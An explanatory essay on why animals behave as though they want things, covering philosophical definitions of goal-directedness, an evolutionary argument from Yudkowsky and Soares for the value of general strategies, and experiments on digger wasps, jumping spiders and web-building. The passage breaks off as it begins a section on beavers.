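# Why animals behave as though they want things: the explanation from evolution and general strategies

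## What does it mean to behave as though one wants something?

Many animals keep working towards food, shelter or safety when something blocks the usual way. A frog trapped underwater by an upturned jar, for example, swims back down and around the rim to reach the air. Biologists and philosophers have given this behaviour several names (goal-directedness, purposiveness, teleonomy), and most have wanted to explain it without assuming that nature has a plan or that future events cause present ones. One evolutionary explanation for why so many animals behave this way is that those with general strategies for reaching an outcome survived and reproduced better than those with fixed routines. Testing this explanation requires a definition of the behaviour, and a good one has been hard to write.

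Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the risks of artificial intelligence, call behaving as though one wants something "wantlike" behaviour in *The Road to Wanting*, a 2025 essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Something behaves in a wantlike way if it keeps steering towards one outcome from varied starting points and around varied obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. That outcome is its goal.

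### From a rock to a frog

Yudkowsky and Soares do not count a rock rolling down a hill as wantlike, because a ravine halfway down will hold it for good. A physicist might still loosely say that the rock wants to be nearer the centre of the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares would start to call an object wantlike if it met one high ravine after another and changed course each time to get all the way to the bottom.

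A marble in a bowl comes a little closer than the rock to behaving as though it wants something. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and rolls back if pushed away. Ball (2023) points out in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, a survey of research on agency, that a planet's orbit recovers in much the same way after a passing comet disturbs it. The marble therefore has a dependable end state as well as the rock's tendency to fall, but it still has no means of getting past a ridge.

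A house thermostat has a part that measures and a part that acts. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes, because one metal expands more than the other. The bend trips a switch for the heater at 70°F and another for the air conditioner at 74°F. The thermostat keeps the house between those temperatures by heating it on a frosty night and cooling it on a hot afternoon.

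Now suppose the thermometer sticks at 67°F. The heater comes on and keeps running, however hot the rooms become. The thermostat doesn't predict that heating will raise the reading, so it can't detect a failure when the reading stays the same. It also doesn't search for a different action or learn from the result of the last one. In effect, the thermostat steers its own reading, and it controls the temperature of the house only as long as the reading rises and falls with that temperature.

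William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) gives a classic description of the step from devices like this to animals. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if someone lays a card over the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card indefinitely and never go round it. Romeo moves towards Juliet in as straight a line as the filings do, but when he meets a wall, he finds a way over. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". He drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck under an upturned jar, although a slight sideways drift would free them, whereas the frog explores until it finds the way out.

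James treated the pursuit of an end and a choice of means as the test of mind. That is a much stronger claim than calling the behaviour wantlike, and some of the experiments he retold make it look risky. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed the cerebral hemispheres of frogs and found that they would often still dive and escape from under a glass bell. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot; if the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some of James's contemporaries concluded that there is intelligence in the spinal cord, but one could equally conclude that much flexible pursuit needs no intelligence. James declined to judge whether his contemporaries had reasoned well, and we don't need to judge it to use a definition confined to behaviour.

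### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

Half a century later, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that purpose can be studied in the same way in machines and organisms, by looking only at what goes in and what comes out. The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

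Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, even though its maker had a purpose, because there is no final condition towards which the hands are moving. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, and it depends on negative feedback. Signals from the target indicate how large the error is at each moment, and the steering mechanism acts to reduce it. If every correction overshoots, the swings grow and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They treated prediction as a further refinement, present in a cat that runs towards where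 a mouse is about to be, but not in an amoeba that follows the source it is reacting to.

Gerd Sommerhoff, writing in 1950, wanted one account of goal-directedness to cover people, simpler organisms and machines. He looked for it in flexibility, that is, in a system's capacity to modify its behaviour with respect to its target. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel drew on this work in lectures he gave in 1977, and his two criteria have been the usual starting point ever since:

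- *Persistence* is returning to the course towards an outcome after a disturbance.
- *Plasticity* is being able to reach the same outcome by different routes or from different starting points.

Nagel's own example was the water content of human blood, which several bodily mechanisms hold at about 90 per cent. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) uses the torpedo again. The torpedo shows persistence when the noise of passing whales draws it off course and it turns back towards the ship after they have gone. It also finds the ship whether it was launched from the south or from the west, which is plasticity.

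Lee and McShea then quantified persistence and plasticity. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards the goal from wherever a disturbance has left it. They measure plasticity by how much longer the entity's path becomes as its starting point moves further away, compared with the increase for an ideal traveller who goes straight to the goal. They applied the measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient. They interpret the results as showing that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that persistence and plasticity vary partly independently. They set no threshold above which a thing counts as goal-directed, so their measures can be used to compare two species but not to determine whether either is goal-directed.

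### The trouble with the marble

The marble meets both criteria, since it rolls back after a push and reaches the bottom from any side. Nagel thought this was plainly wrong, because the marble's behaviour simply follows from physical law, and he took a further condition, called orthogonality, from Sommerhoff. Patrick Suppes, in his 1980 review of Nagel's *Teleology Revisited*, says this condition requires the variables controlling the process to be independent of one another over their normal range.

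In a house with a thermostat, for example, any amount of cold outside could in principle go with any heater setting. The thermostat makes the heater compensate for the cold, and if someone cuts the wire, the heater stops doing so. The marble's position and the force on it can't vary independently, because its distance from the bottom of the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back. Lee and McShea explain Nagel's reason in terms of parts. The torpedo contains several components that respond to one another, and the marble in the bowl does not.

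The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr excluded the marble for a different reason. He called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches its end through natural law alone and "teleonomic" if an internal program guides it there. Samir Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) describes Mayr's mature view, in which a teleonomic process stops at an endpoint encoded in the program, which Mayr thought of as mainly genetic. Because the program exists before the process begins, the future endpoint doesn't have to cause the earlier steps. The program can be closed, meaning hard-wired, or open, meaning that it can incorporate what the animal learns. Mayr accepted that feedback makes teleonomic processes more precise but denied that it defines them.

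Nagel had several objections to this. He argued that the knee reflex follows a program though nobody would call it goal-directed, and that people recognise goal-directed behaviour without ever seeing a program. Okasha rightly finds the last argument unconvincing, since how we usually detect something need not be what makes it what it is. Okasha's own objection to Mayr is that genes respond to their surroundings all the time, and that modern genetics gives little support to the picture of a genome that issues instructions.

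Okasha does not think Nagel's version works either. A salmon may head for its natal stream even though the stream has dried up, and then there is no goal for feedback to come from. Observed behaviour also tends to fit more than one candidate goal. Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes may instead share something internal, most plausibly a state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about, which need not be conscious. If not, they may share only the impression they make on human observers, who are prone to see purpose everywhere.

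The dispute over what counts as goal-directed is still open. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, a state to which a system keeps returning while energy flows through it. This definition would exclude the marble, which comes to rest at equilibrium. Tugby, in *Teleology*, is more inclusive and thinks even the water cycle might well be goal-directed.

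The exact border matters less for explaining animals than these arguments suggest. Because marbles leave no offspring, an evolutionary explanation only has to compare animals that steer more flexibly with those that steer less flexibly, and a difference of degree is enough for that.

### Goals and functions

The *function* of a trait is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. A stag's antlers have a function, but Okasha observes that it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything in the way a behaviour does. When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, they are often the same. For example, attracting a mate is both the goal and the function of a bird's courtship dance.

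The goal and function of a behavior can also differ. The standard example is from the philosopher Larry Wright in 1973. Some freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. Wright held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experiments with lamps can establish. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha accepts the distinction but says that, although light is the main cue to which the plankton respond, the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators. Wright's point still holds, because plankton that follow a lamp in a laboratory tank successfully pursue their goal but gain nothing by it if no predator is near.

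### How a behaviour works and why it evolved

Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that some of those differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Variants that leave more offspring become more common over the generations. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, defines the process as the differential reproduction of genes and gene combinations, and calls it mechanistic. Biologists call a variant's expected reproductive success its fitness. Natural selection has no foresight, even though it has produced animals that look ahead.

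"How does this behaviour work?" and "why did it evolve?" have different answers, a distinction that biologists usually trace to Mayr (1961). The plankton's behaviour works through whatever links a change in light to swimming up or down. It probably evolved because ancestors that moved with the light were eaten less often. Selection acted on those ancestors and left a mechanism that now runs without selection guiding it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction for the thermostat. The engineer who built it predicted what would happen when the heater came on at 70°F, but the device contains no such prediction. They add that a feedback loop that once kept an organism alive can kill it in a new environment.

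Neither answer settles what, if anything, the animal feels. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), a chapter that builds on Nagel's two criteria, holds that goal-directedness does not require intentionality, that is, thought about the goal. Ball reports that few researchers now make biological agency depend on conscious intention. To show why talk of goals is useful, he imagines someone dropping a cannonball and a pigeon from a tower. Newton's laws are enough to predict the cannonball's path. The pigeon obeys the same laws, but predicting even roughly what it will do requires supposing that it is trying to avoid hitting the ground. That supposition is useful whether or not the pigeon feels anything, so watching the bird fly off doesn't show whether it really wants to stay up.

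## What is the argument that evolution favours wantlike behaviour?

The pigeon steers away from the ground, and many other animals steer towards or away from things just as reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares put this down to the advantage of general strategies over fixed routines, and support the claim mostly with examples, such as a digger wasp checking its burrow and a beaver mending its dam. Set out in steps, their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

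1. Environments vary in ways that affect whether an animal survives and reproduces.
2. A fixed routine, meaning a set sequence of responses to cues, fails when conditions differ from those it suits.
3. An animal that learns from experience, predicts the results of its actions and searches for an action with a good result can cope with more conditions.
4. Even a small amount of learning, prediction or search is worth having.
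5. Natural selection therefore accumulates these abilities over many generations, and behaviour becomes more and more wantlike.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not state the premise about varying environments. They also take for granted that offspring inherit some of the differences in these abilities, as selection requires.

The argument is compatible with branching evolution and does not imply that all animals are climbing one ladder. We should expect more flexible behaviour in lineages where flexibility was an advantage, while other lineages may keep their routines or even lose abilities they once had. Yudkowsky and Soares call the old ranking of creatures, with insects near the bottom and humans at the top, naive, although they think it contained a large grain of truth. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) describes the temptation to think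 of cognitive evolution as a line and the usual reply that evolution branches, then asks whether a few important inventions might still fall into a natural order.

### Memorised turns and a street map

Yudkowsky and Soares compare two drivers. One has memorised the turns for getting from A to B, with rules such as turning left at the petrol station. The other has learnt the street map and can plot a route between any two points. They may do equally well on the usual trip. But if roadworks block the street after the petrol station, the driver who memorised the turns has no rule to follow, while the driver who knows the map picks another street.

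The map also saves a lot of learning when there are many trips. A town with 20 destinations has 380 possible trips, counting each direction separately. A driver who memorises turns needs a list for every trip, while one who learns the map learns each street once and can then work out any trip, including those nobody has shown them.

In this comparison the map is a *world-model*, information in the driver's head that lets the driver predict where each turn will lead. The driver also needs a way to search through possible routes and a way to judge which predicted result is best. *Planning* means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the results of several actions. It produces wantlike behaviour because the destination affects the choice. A list of turns doesn't include B, but the driver with the map chooses each turn because it leads to B, and so keeps heading there when the obstacles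 change.

Many drivers fall between these two. Someone who has memorised the usual turns but also knows one side street can get around one blocked road, so will sometimes arrive when a pure memoriser does not. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference between following a policy and planning matters in the same way when animals move gradually from one to the other.

The comparison leaves out some of an animal's difficulties. Learning a map takes time and memory, and a person who only drives to work benefits little from it. The driver also starts with a destination, whereas a thirsty animal that has noticed both food and a predator must choose where to go.

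### What a mouse's brain costs

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even small amounts of flexibility helped real animals. Brains use energy, so if extra flexibility had brought no advantage until an animal reached human intelligence, they reason, a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's and used as little energy. A mouse's brain is much larger, so the extra tissue must have been useful enough to justify the energy it used, well short of human intelligence.

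This is good evidence that a larger brain did something useful for the mouse's ancestors, since selection tends to remove organs that use a lot of energy and bring no benefit. It is much weaker evidence that the benefit was planning, because a larger brain might instead provide sharper senses or control a bigger body with more muscles. The inference also assumes that selection is efficient enough to remove waste. According to Robert Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha has argued that theory does not guarantee that selection maximises fitness. On his view, biologists need evidence to justify treating traits as adaptations, and that includes large brains.

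### Godfrey-Smith on environmental complexity

The idea that flexible minds are a response to a changeable world is older than Yudkowsky and Soares's essay. Godfrey-Smith defended a well-known version in a 1996 book and called it the environmental complexity thesis. His shortest statement of it is that "the function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity". Complexity here means variety that matters to the organism.

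*The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018) illustrates the thesis with the reed warbler, which sometimes finds a cuckoo's egg in its nest. The egg can look very much like the warbler's own. A warbler will make fewer mistakes if it is more likely to reject an egg when it has recently seen cuckoos nearby, or when it hasn't yet laid any eggs that season.

A warbler could do this with two fixed routines, one for keeping eggs and one for rejecting them, and a few cues for switching between them. It would be coping with environmental complexity without having to predict anything or invent a new way of removing an egg. A reviewer in Times Higher Education noted that Godfrey-Smith's thesis does not depend on any particular theory of mental mechanisms. The thesis therefore supports the premises about varying environments and failing routines, but it gives no special reason to expect planning. Seth,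 in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, likewise distinguishes complex behaviour from complex mechanisms, and treats either as a possible response to a variable environment.

Other critics doubt that the pressure came mainly from outside the animal. Fred Keijzer has argued that the earliest nervous systems coordinated muscles, before sensing the outside world mattered much. Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, suggest that the environmental complexity thesis may be less suited to explaining how the organisation of animal bodies began. In a 3:16am interview, *Philosophy of Biology*, Godfrey-Smith said he still sees something in the thesis but was wrong to defend it in an externalist form, which explains what is inside an organism by what is outside it. If nervous systems grew partly because complicated bodies are hard to control,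 we can infer even less about the value of planning from the size of a mouse's brain.

### Drives or preferences?

An animal also has to choose which outcome to pursue. Kim Sterelny, a philosopher who tried in 2003 to explain how states like beliefs and desires could have evolved, thought this was often the easier part of the problem. Other organisms may gain by sending false signals, as the cuckoo does with its egg. An animal can therefore benefit from something like a belief about the world, which doesn't depend on a single cue. But the signals inside its own body come from parts that benefit from its survival, so Sterelny expected hunger and thirst to be reliable guides. He thought most creatures could manage with a fairly fixed ranking of drives and didn't need preferences.

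Some sea slugs seem to work roughly like this. They eat almost anything, and would eat their own eggs if a hormone they release while laying didn't suppress feeding. The slug never has to weigh an egg's value as food against its value as offspring.

Spurrett thinks many animals have preferences, meaning internal states that represent how much each available action is worth in the present situation. These states needn't be conscious, and an animal can have them without representing a goal. They are useful because an animal's options differ in kind. One place may offer water and safety, while another offers food and a chance of mating but also a predator. Calories can't measure the worth of every option, because the scarce resource is sometimes energy, sometimes water and sometimes time. Spurrett argues that a more abstract common scale lets an animal rank all its options together and so choose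 a better one more often.

He has two main replies to Sterelny:

- Signals from the body are less clear than Sterelny supposed. An artificial sweetener triggers receptors that normally respond to digestible sugar. To judge temperature, the brain has to combine signals from receptors that lie unevenly across the skin; the human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one.
- A strict ranking of drives wastes opportunities. If any amount of safety outranks any amount of food, a starving animal will give up a large meal to avoid a tiny risk. In fact, very hungry animals often accept risks that well-fed ones avoid.

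Part of the disagreement may be over terminology, since Spurrett accepts that drives would serve much the same function as his preferences if they varied in strength.

Spurrett also cites experiments in which monkeys chose between targets by moving their eyes and received juice as a reward. Before a monkey moved its eyes, activity in the brain areas for each possible movement varied with the reward the monkey could expect from that movement. Later work found that neurons of this kind also reflected the value of social rewards. This is better evidence for a common scale than the juice experiments alone, because an animal could compare amounts of juice without a scale that covers other rewards.

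Spurrett is more careful than Yudkowsky and Soares about when his argument applies. He expects selection to favour preferences only if their benefits outweigh their drawbacks and evolution can produce them from what already exists. Where simple cues always indicate the right action, preferences may add nothing. He doesn't claim that efficient choice is impossible without them, and he expects real preferences to be incomplete and inaccurate because accuracy takes a lot of resources. His argument therefore supports a way of ranking actions, which is one of the things the driver with the map needs. An animal could in principle rank actions without having a map or even being able to learn.

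### Is the argument circular?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that animals pursue outcomes because earlier animals that did so left more offspring. This can sound circular, as if animals pursue outcomes because pursuing outcomes is a good way to get them. But if a frog searches for air today because earlier frogs that searched left more descendants than frogs that didn't, the explanation isn't circular, because leaving descendants is different from reaching air.

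The argument would be circular if biologists called a strategy general merely because animals that used it left more offspring, so they need to measure generality separately. They might count the kinds of obstacle an animal can get past, or use Lee and McShea's measures of persistence and plasticity, and then check whether animals with higher scores leave more offspring.

Biologists also have to count the young, because whether a behaviour looks good or bad for an animal can be misleading. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die shortly after the breeding season. Males live longer if experimenters keep them from mating. To find out whether the frantic mating is a mistake, biologists have to compare how many offspring different males father.

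Selection explains how wantlike behaviour spread, but only partly explains where it came from. Selection acts on variants that already exist, so the first animal that could learn from a failure did not get that ability from selection for learning. But once a slight ability is common, further changes can build on it in many more animals. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends on the premise that even small amounts of such abilities are useful. If a little planning were useless, planning would have had to appear almost complete, by luck.

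Spurrett suggests how the ability to rank actions might have started. An animal can't turn its eyes up and down at the same time, so its nervous system needs circuits that select only one of several conflicting movements. A signal of how much each movement is worth could then influence which one the circuit selects. As tentative evidence that this happened, he cites nematode worms, which he describes as apparently unable to learn from rewards. Dopamine, a chemical involved in reward in many other animals, still affects how the worms move. This account is plausible, but the worms are weak evidence for it.

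### Is agency a product of evolution or a cause of it?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat goal-directed behaviour as a product of selection. Some biologists think this behaviour also helps to explain how organisms evolve, and they call the capacity for it biological agency. In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to conditions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Sultan denies that agency involves conscious desire or anything beyond physical processes.

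The best evidence for agency as a cause comes from animals that try something new. Suppose some members of a population start eating an unfamiliar plant. No gene makes them eat that particular plant, but once they depend on it, selection will favour individuals that digest it well. Biologists call this behavioural drive. In the related Baldwin effect, animals first learn a behaviour, perhaps from one another, which creates selective pressures that eventually make the behaviour innate. In both cases the animals' choices come before the genetic change and are part of its cause.

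DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that biologists need to explain goal-directedness and that it does not itself explain anything. They accept that an organism's response depends on its circumstances and that a whole cell or tissue can influence its own parts. In their view, complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection account for all this.

DiFrisco and Gawne argue most persuasively that if an organism's behaviour is the only evidence of its goal, citing the goal adds nothing to a description of the behaviour. Animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but biologists do not conclude that death is their goal. Selection provides an independent standard for identifying goals, because biologists can ask which outcomes raised the fitness of an organism's ancestors. DiFrisco and Gawne also consider wound healing, where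 saying that the body has the goal of healing does not help predict when healing will fail. Researchers learn more by studying the signals that pass between the cells.

In reply, Ball's *A response to 'Biological agency'* defends a modest version of agency. Ball grants that some advocates have presented agency as a rival to mechanism or natural selection, but he regards it as a real property that has mechanisms and that evolution produced. The same is true of vision, and nobody would claim to have explained that by natural selection without mentioning optics or the nervous system. In his example, a fox that sees a hare may not give chase, because it isn't hungry enough, is unlikely to succeed or has young to look after. Evolution shaped all of these responses, so the fox's behaviour can be called adaptive whatever it does, and calling it adaptive doesn't predict what it will do.

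Ball mostly asks how goal-directed behaviour works, while DiFrisco and Gawne mostly ask why it exists, so Yudkowsky and Soares can accept both answers. Behavioural drive complicates their argument, however. Selection may well explain why an animal tends to explore, but when exploration leads a population to a new food or habitat, the population helps create the conditions that select among its descendants. Flexible behaviour is then partly a cause of varying environments as well as a result of them. This could strengthen the argument, since flexible animals would meet more new conditions in which flexibility is useful.

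There is much less support for the stronger claim that agency explains things that selection and mechanism cannot. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes that a scientific account of agency should give it a place among causes and show that explanations need it. So far nobody has clearly shown that they do. Even the Quanta essay, which is sympathetic to agency, acknowledges that a proper theory of agency does not yet exist.

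Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a position between the two camps. They allow biologists to use goals as shorthand and as a source of hypotheses, provided that a mechanistic explanation could in principle replace them. This shorthand has misled biologists before. They once believed that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, and so missed that the workers collectively control her. On Bourrat and Barron's view, it is reasonable to start with "the frog wants air" if that leads biologists to test what the frog does when someone moves the air.

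### What would count against each premise?

Most of the argument is empirical. The exception is the premise that a routine fails outside the conditions it suits, which is close to true by definition, although how often this happens and how much it costs are matters of fact. Different findings would count against each step:

- *Environments vary in ways that matter.* This would be false of a species whose food, predators and surroundings had stayed much the same for many generations. It would also give little support to the conclusion if a reliable cue accompanied every important change, because an animal could then manage by switching between routines.
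- *Fixed routines fail when conditions change.* The premise would carry little weight if animals with fixed routines rarely met conditions that defeated them, or lost few offspring when they did.
- *Learning, prediction and search cope with more conditions.* It would count against this if animals with more of these abilities did no better than animals with fixed routines on problems that were new to both.
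- *Small amounts already pay.* This would be wrong if slightly better learners left no more offspring than others, even in changeable environments, once they had paid for the extra brain tissue and the time spent learning. Yudkowsky and Soares offer only the mouse's brain as evidence, so this premise most needs testing.
- *Selection accumulates these abilities.* This would fail if offspring did not inherit the differences, or if populations that lived in changeable conditions for many generations became no more flexible. Comparisons between species could also count against it. *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017) proposes a way of using genome sequences and signalling systems to pick out bacteria that are likely to behave in complex ways in complex niches. If the bacteria it picked out turned out to behave no more flexibly than others, the link between complex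 environments and flexible behaviour would look weaker.

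## Do wasps, spiders and beavers follow routines or pursue outcomes?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe some animals, such as the digger wasp, as barely a step above a thermostat. They think a spider's web-building is comparable. They believe the beaver almost certainly thinks at a more general level, though they admit this is a guess. Experiments on these animals don't support such a clear ranking.

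### Fabre's forty repetitions

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* provides her young with fresh food. She paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside for a moment. Then she comes out, pulls the cricket in and lays an egg beside it.

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre waited until a wasp was underground and moved her cricket a few inches away. She came up, brought the cricket back to the entrance and went down again without it. Fabre did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. He published the result in 1879, and an English translation appeared in 1915.

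Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that Fabre's text goes on to report a different result. After two or three trials, a wasp at another colony of the same species seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, at a third site, Fabre found wasps that inspected the burrow again every time he moved the cricket. He concluded that the flexible wasps were a minority. Keijzer points out that Fabre gave no reason for this conclusion, although it suited his view that God had created each species together with its behaviour.

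The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test around 1900 with a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day, the wasp went back down into her burrow alone four times, then dragged the grasshopper in. She also broke the pattern on both later days of testing, but on the last day she did so only after seven repetitions. The Peckhams showed that a wasp can abandon the routine, but not that she remembers the next day that it failed.

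H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described both Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' result in *The Science of Life* (1931). The engineer Dean Wooldridge apparently took the story from there for a 1963 book on the brain. He left out the Peckhams, Fabre's name and any hint that wasps differ, and he likened the behaviour to a computer's subroutines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter then quoted Wooldridge to a much larger audience, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks clever. Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful, mentioning Fabre's second colony and suggesting that its wasps may have been following slightly less rigid rules, or that the first colony was stuck in something like a cognitive glitch.

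### What later tests found

Other biologists went on testing digger wasps in this way until at least 1985. Keijzer collected their results:

| Who ran the test | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baerends (1941) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions before the wasp dragged her caterpillar straight in |
| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 repetitions |
| Ribi and Ribi (1979) | *Sphex cognatus* | Several repetitions before the wasp went straight in with her prey |
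| Brockmann (1985) | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 12 repeated the check all 15 times, 10 broke the pattern, 5 gave up looking for the prey and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test. She put the prey in 15 places, up to 8 centimetres from the entrance and in four directions, in random order. When she retested 14 of the wasps, four kept repeating the routine and five broke out of it. Individuals of one species therefore differed a good deal, which makes the contrast between Fabre's colonies less puzzling.

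The 12 wasps that never broke the pattern were still persistent in finding the prey wherever Brockmann put it and bringing it back to the nest. They failed only to take a shortcut that would have stopped Brockmann from moving it again.

The shortcut may also be worse than it looks. Walter Teschner noticed that some *Ammophila sabulosa* wasps turn round inside the burrow and come out head first, ready to grab the caterpillar. For these wasps the visit is partly a way of turning round, so to skip it they have to learn to turn at the entrance instead. Fabre did not make clear whether his wasps turned inside the nest. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and re-entering the nest was almost certainly adaptive, because prey pulled in backwards easily gets stuck.

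Parasites are another reason to check. Rosenheim (2021) thinks that a mother wasp or bee who detects a parasite in her nest should probably stop investing in it and start another. In a greenhouse experiment Rosenheim describes, nesting bees spent more time in their nests when a brood parasite was present, but left each offspring the same amount of food. None of this proves that a fortieth check is worthwhile. Testing that would require comparing how many young survive when wasps repeat the check and when they skip it.

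Teschner also watched wasps nesting on sandy slopes, where caterpillars often slide away on their own. One wasp carried her caterpillar up to the entrance six times, and each time she failed to grab it quickly enough after turning round. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned. He took this as evidence that at least some wasps can develop a new way to solve a problem.

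### Remembering nine nests

Some digger wasps make a much more important inspection than the brief one Fabre interrupted, returning to a nest days later to see how the larva is doing. *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp* describes this in *Ammophila pubescens*, which puts one caterpillar in a burrow, lays an egg on it, seals the burrow and comes back after two or three days. If the larva is healthy, the mother starts bringing more caterpillars. If the egg has not hatched, she waits, and if parasites have got in, she abandons the nest.

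Gerard Baerends, whose wasps went through Fabre's test up to twenty times, had already shown that a related inspection affects what the mother does next. He replaced natural burrows with plaster nests so that he could add or remove caterpillars. The wasp adjusted how much food she brought according to what she had found, and the effect lasted for the rest of the day and even into the next, while she was also looking after other nests.

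Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster studied wild *Ammophila* on a heath in Surrey and published their results in 2025. The wasps remembered the locations of up to nine nests, according to the University of Cambridge. They fed their offspring in order of age, which made starvation less likely, and waited longer before feeding those that had already received more food. The team also swapped caterpillars while mothers were preparing their burrows. Mothers given larger caterpillars waited longer before bringing more, and started other offspring in the meantime, according to the British radio station LBC. Only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest.

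The mothers made some mistakes, especially when they had more offspring or when a death changed the feeding order. They could have kept to this schedule by following a few rules, such as feeding the oldest hungry larva first and waiting longer after a large caterpillar. Following these rules would still require up-to-date information about each nest, which a fixed sequence of responses does not use. In a University of Exeter news release, Field said that the study shows why natural selection has favoured such memory in these wasps, despite its likely disadvantages.

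A wasp also has to learn where each nest is. In an experiment described in *An 'instinct for learning'*, the biologist Niko Tinbergen set a ring of pine cones around a wasp's nest and moved the ring after she had left. When she returned, she searched inside the moved ring. *Digger wasps Microbembex monodonta SAY rely exclusively on visual cues* (Cormons and Zeil, 2023) found that nearby landmarks help another digger wasp only if she can also see the wider view. These wasps learn a new layout for each burrow, but rearranging the landmarks can still mislead them.

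Fabre found a stranger failure in mason bees, which build nests of mortar on pebbles. *Exchanging the Nests* describes how he moved a pebble two yards while the bee was away. She flew straight to the empty spot and searched it again and again, sometimes passing a few inches above her nest. When he moved a pebble only one yard, the bee would eventually land on it, put her head into the cell she had been filling and then go back to searching the old site. Days later the cell was still open and half full of honey. Pebbles rarely move, so a bee that returns to the same place will usually find her nest.

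### Is a web built from a recipe?

A spider may have about fifty thousand neurons to control everything it does. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that many of the instructions for its web are similar to the wasp's policies, if not literally "turn left here". This is a reasonable guess, but such instructions can allow for a lot of variation if they include measurements. A spider that attached each turn of thread a certain distance from the last could fill gaps of many shapes without any information about what the finished web should look like.

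In a 1973 experiment on the Skylab space station, astronauts released two garden spiders into a frame, where the spiders had to build webs without the body weight they normally rely on. Their first attempts were poor, but within days they were building webs of fairly normal shape, although the thread was thinner than on Earth and varied unusually in thickness. No ancestor of these spiders had ever built a web without gravity, so they must have been able to adjust their movements as they worked rather than follow a fixed sequence. However, two spiders are a very small sample, and relearning how to move is different from choosing a new design.

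Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* provide better evidence that a spider's behaviour can depend on an outcome. They hunt other spiders and often reach them by a roundabout route. Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson reported in 1997 that *Portia* could tell a detour that led to prey from one that did not.

In 2016 Fiona Cross and Jackson published a similar test of 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, including *Portia*. Each spider started on top of a tower, where it could see two boxes, one containing prey. The boxes were too far away to jump to, and water, which these spiders avoid, surrounded the platform below. A separate walkway led from the platform to each box. After climbing down, the spider could no longer see the prey, and on some trials it had to pass the start of the wrong walkway before reaching the right one. All 15 species chose the correct walkway more often than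 they would have by chance.

A spider that simply approached visible prey would have been stuck at the bottom of the tower. These spiders must have remembered something from the view at the top and used it to choose a path. A spider could do this without a map of the whole arrangement, for example by tracing the walkway back from the prey with its eyes and then heading for the place where its gaze ended. Even so, the prey's location determined which walkway it took, as a destination determines the turns of a driver with a street map. *Portia* has a very small brain, so we should be cautious about inferring from neuron counts alone that spiders follow recipes and beavers don't.

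### The sound of running water

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a beaver that tries to stop a leak in its dam by whatever means work. If the first twigs rotted and broke, the beaver might learn to avoid similar-looking twigs. Experiments by the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson make this account less certain.

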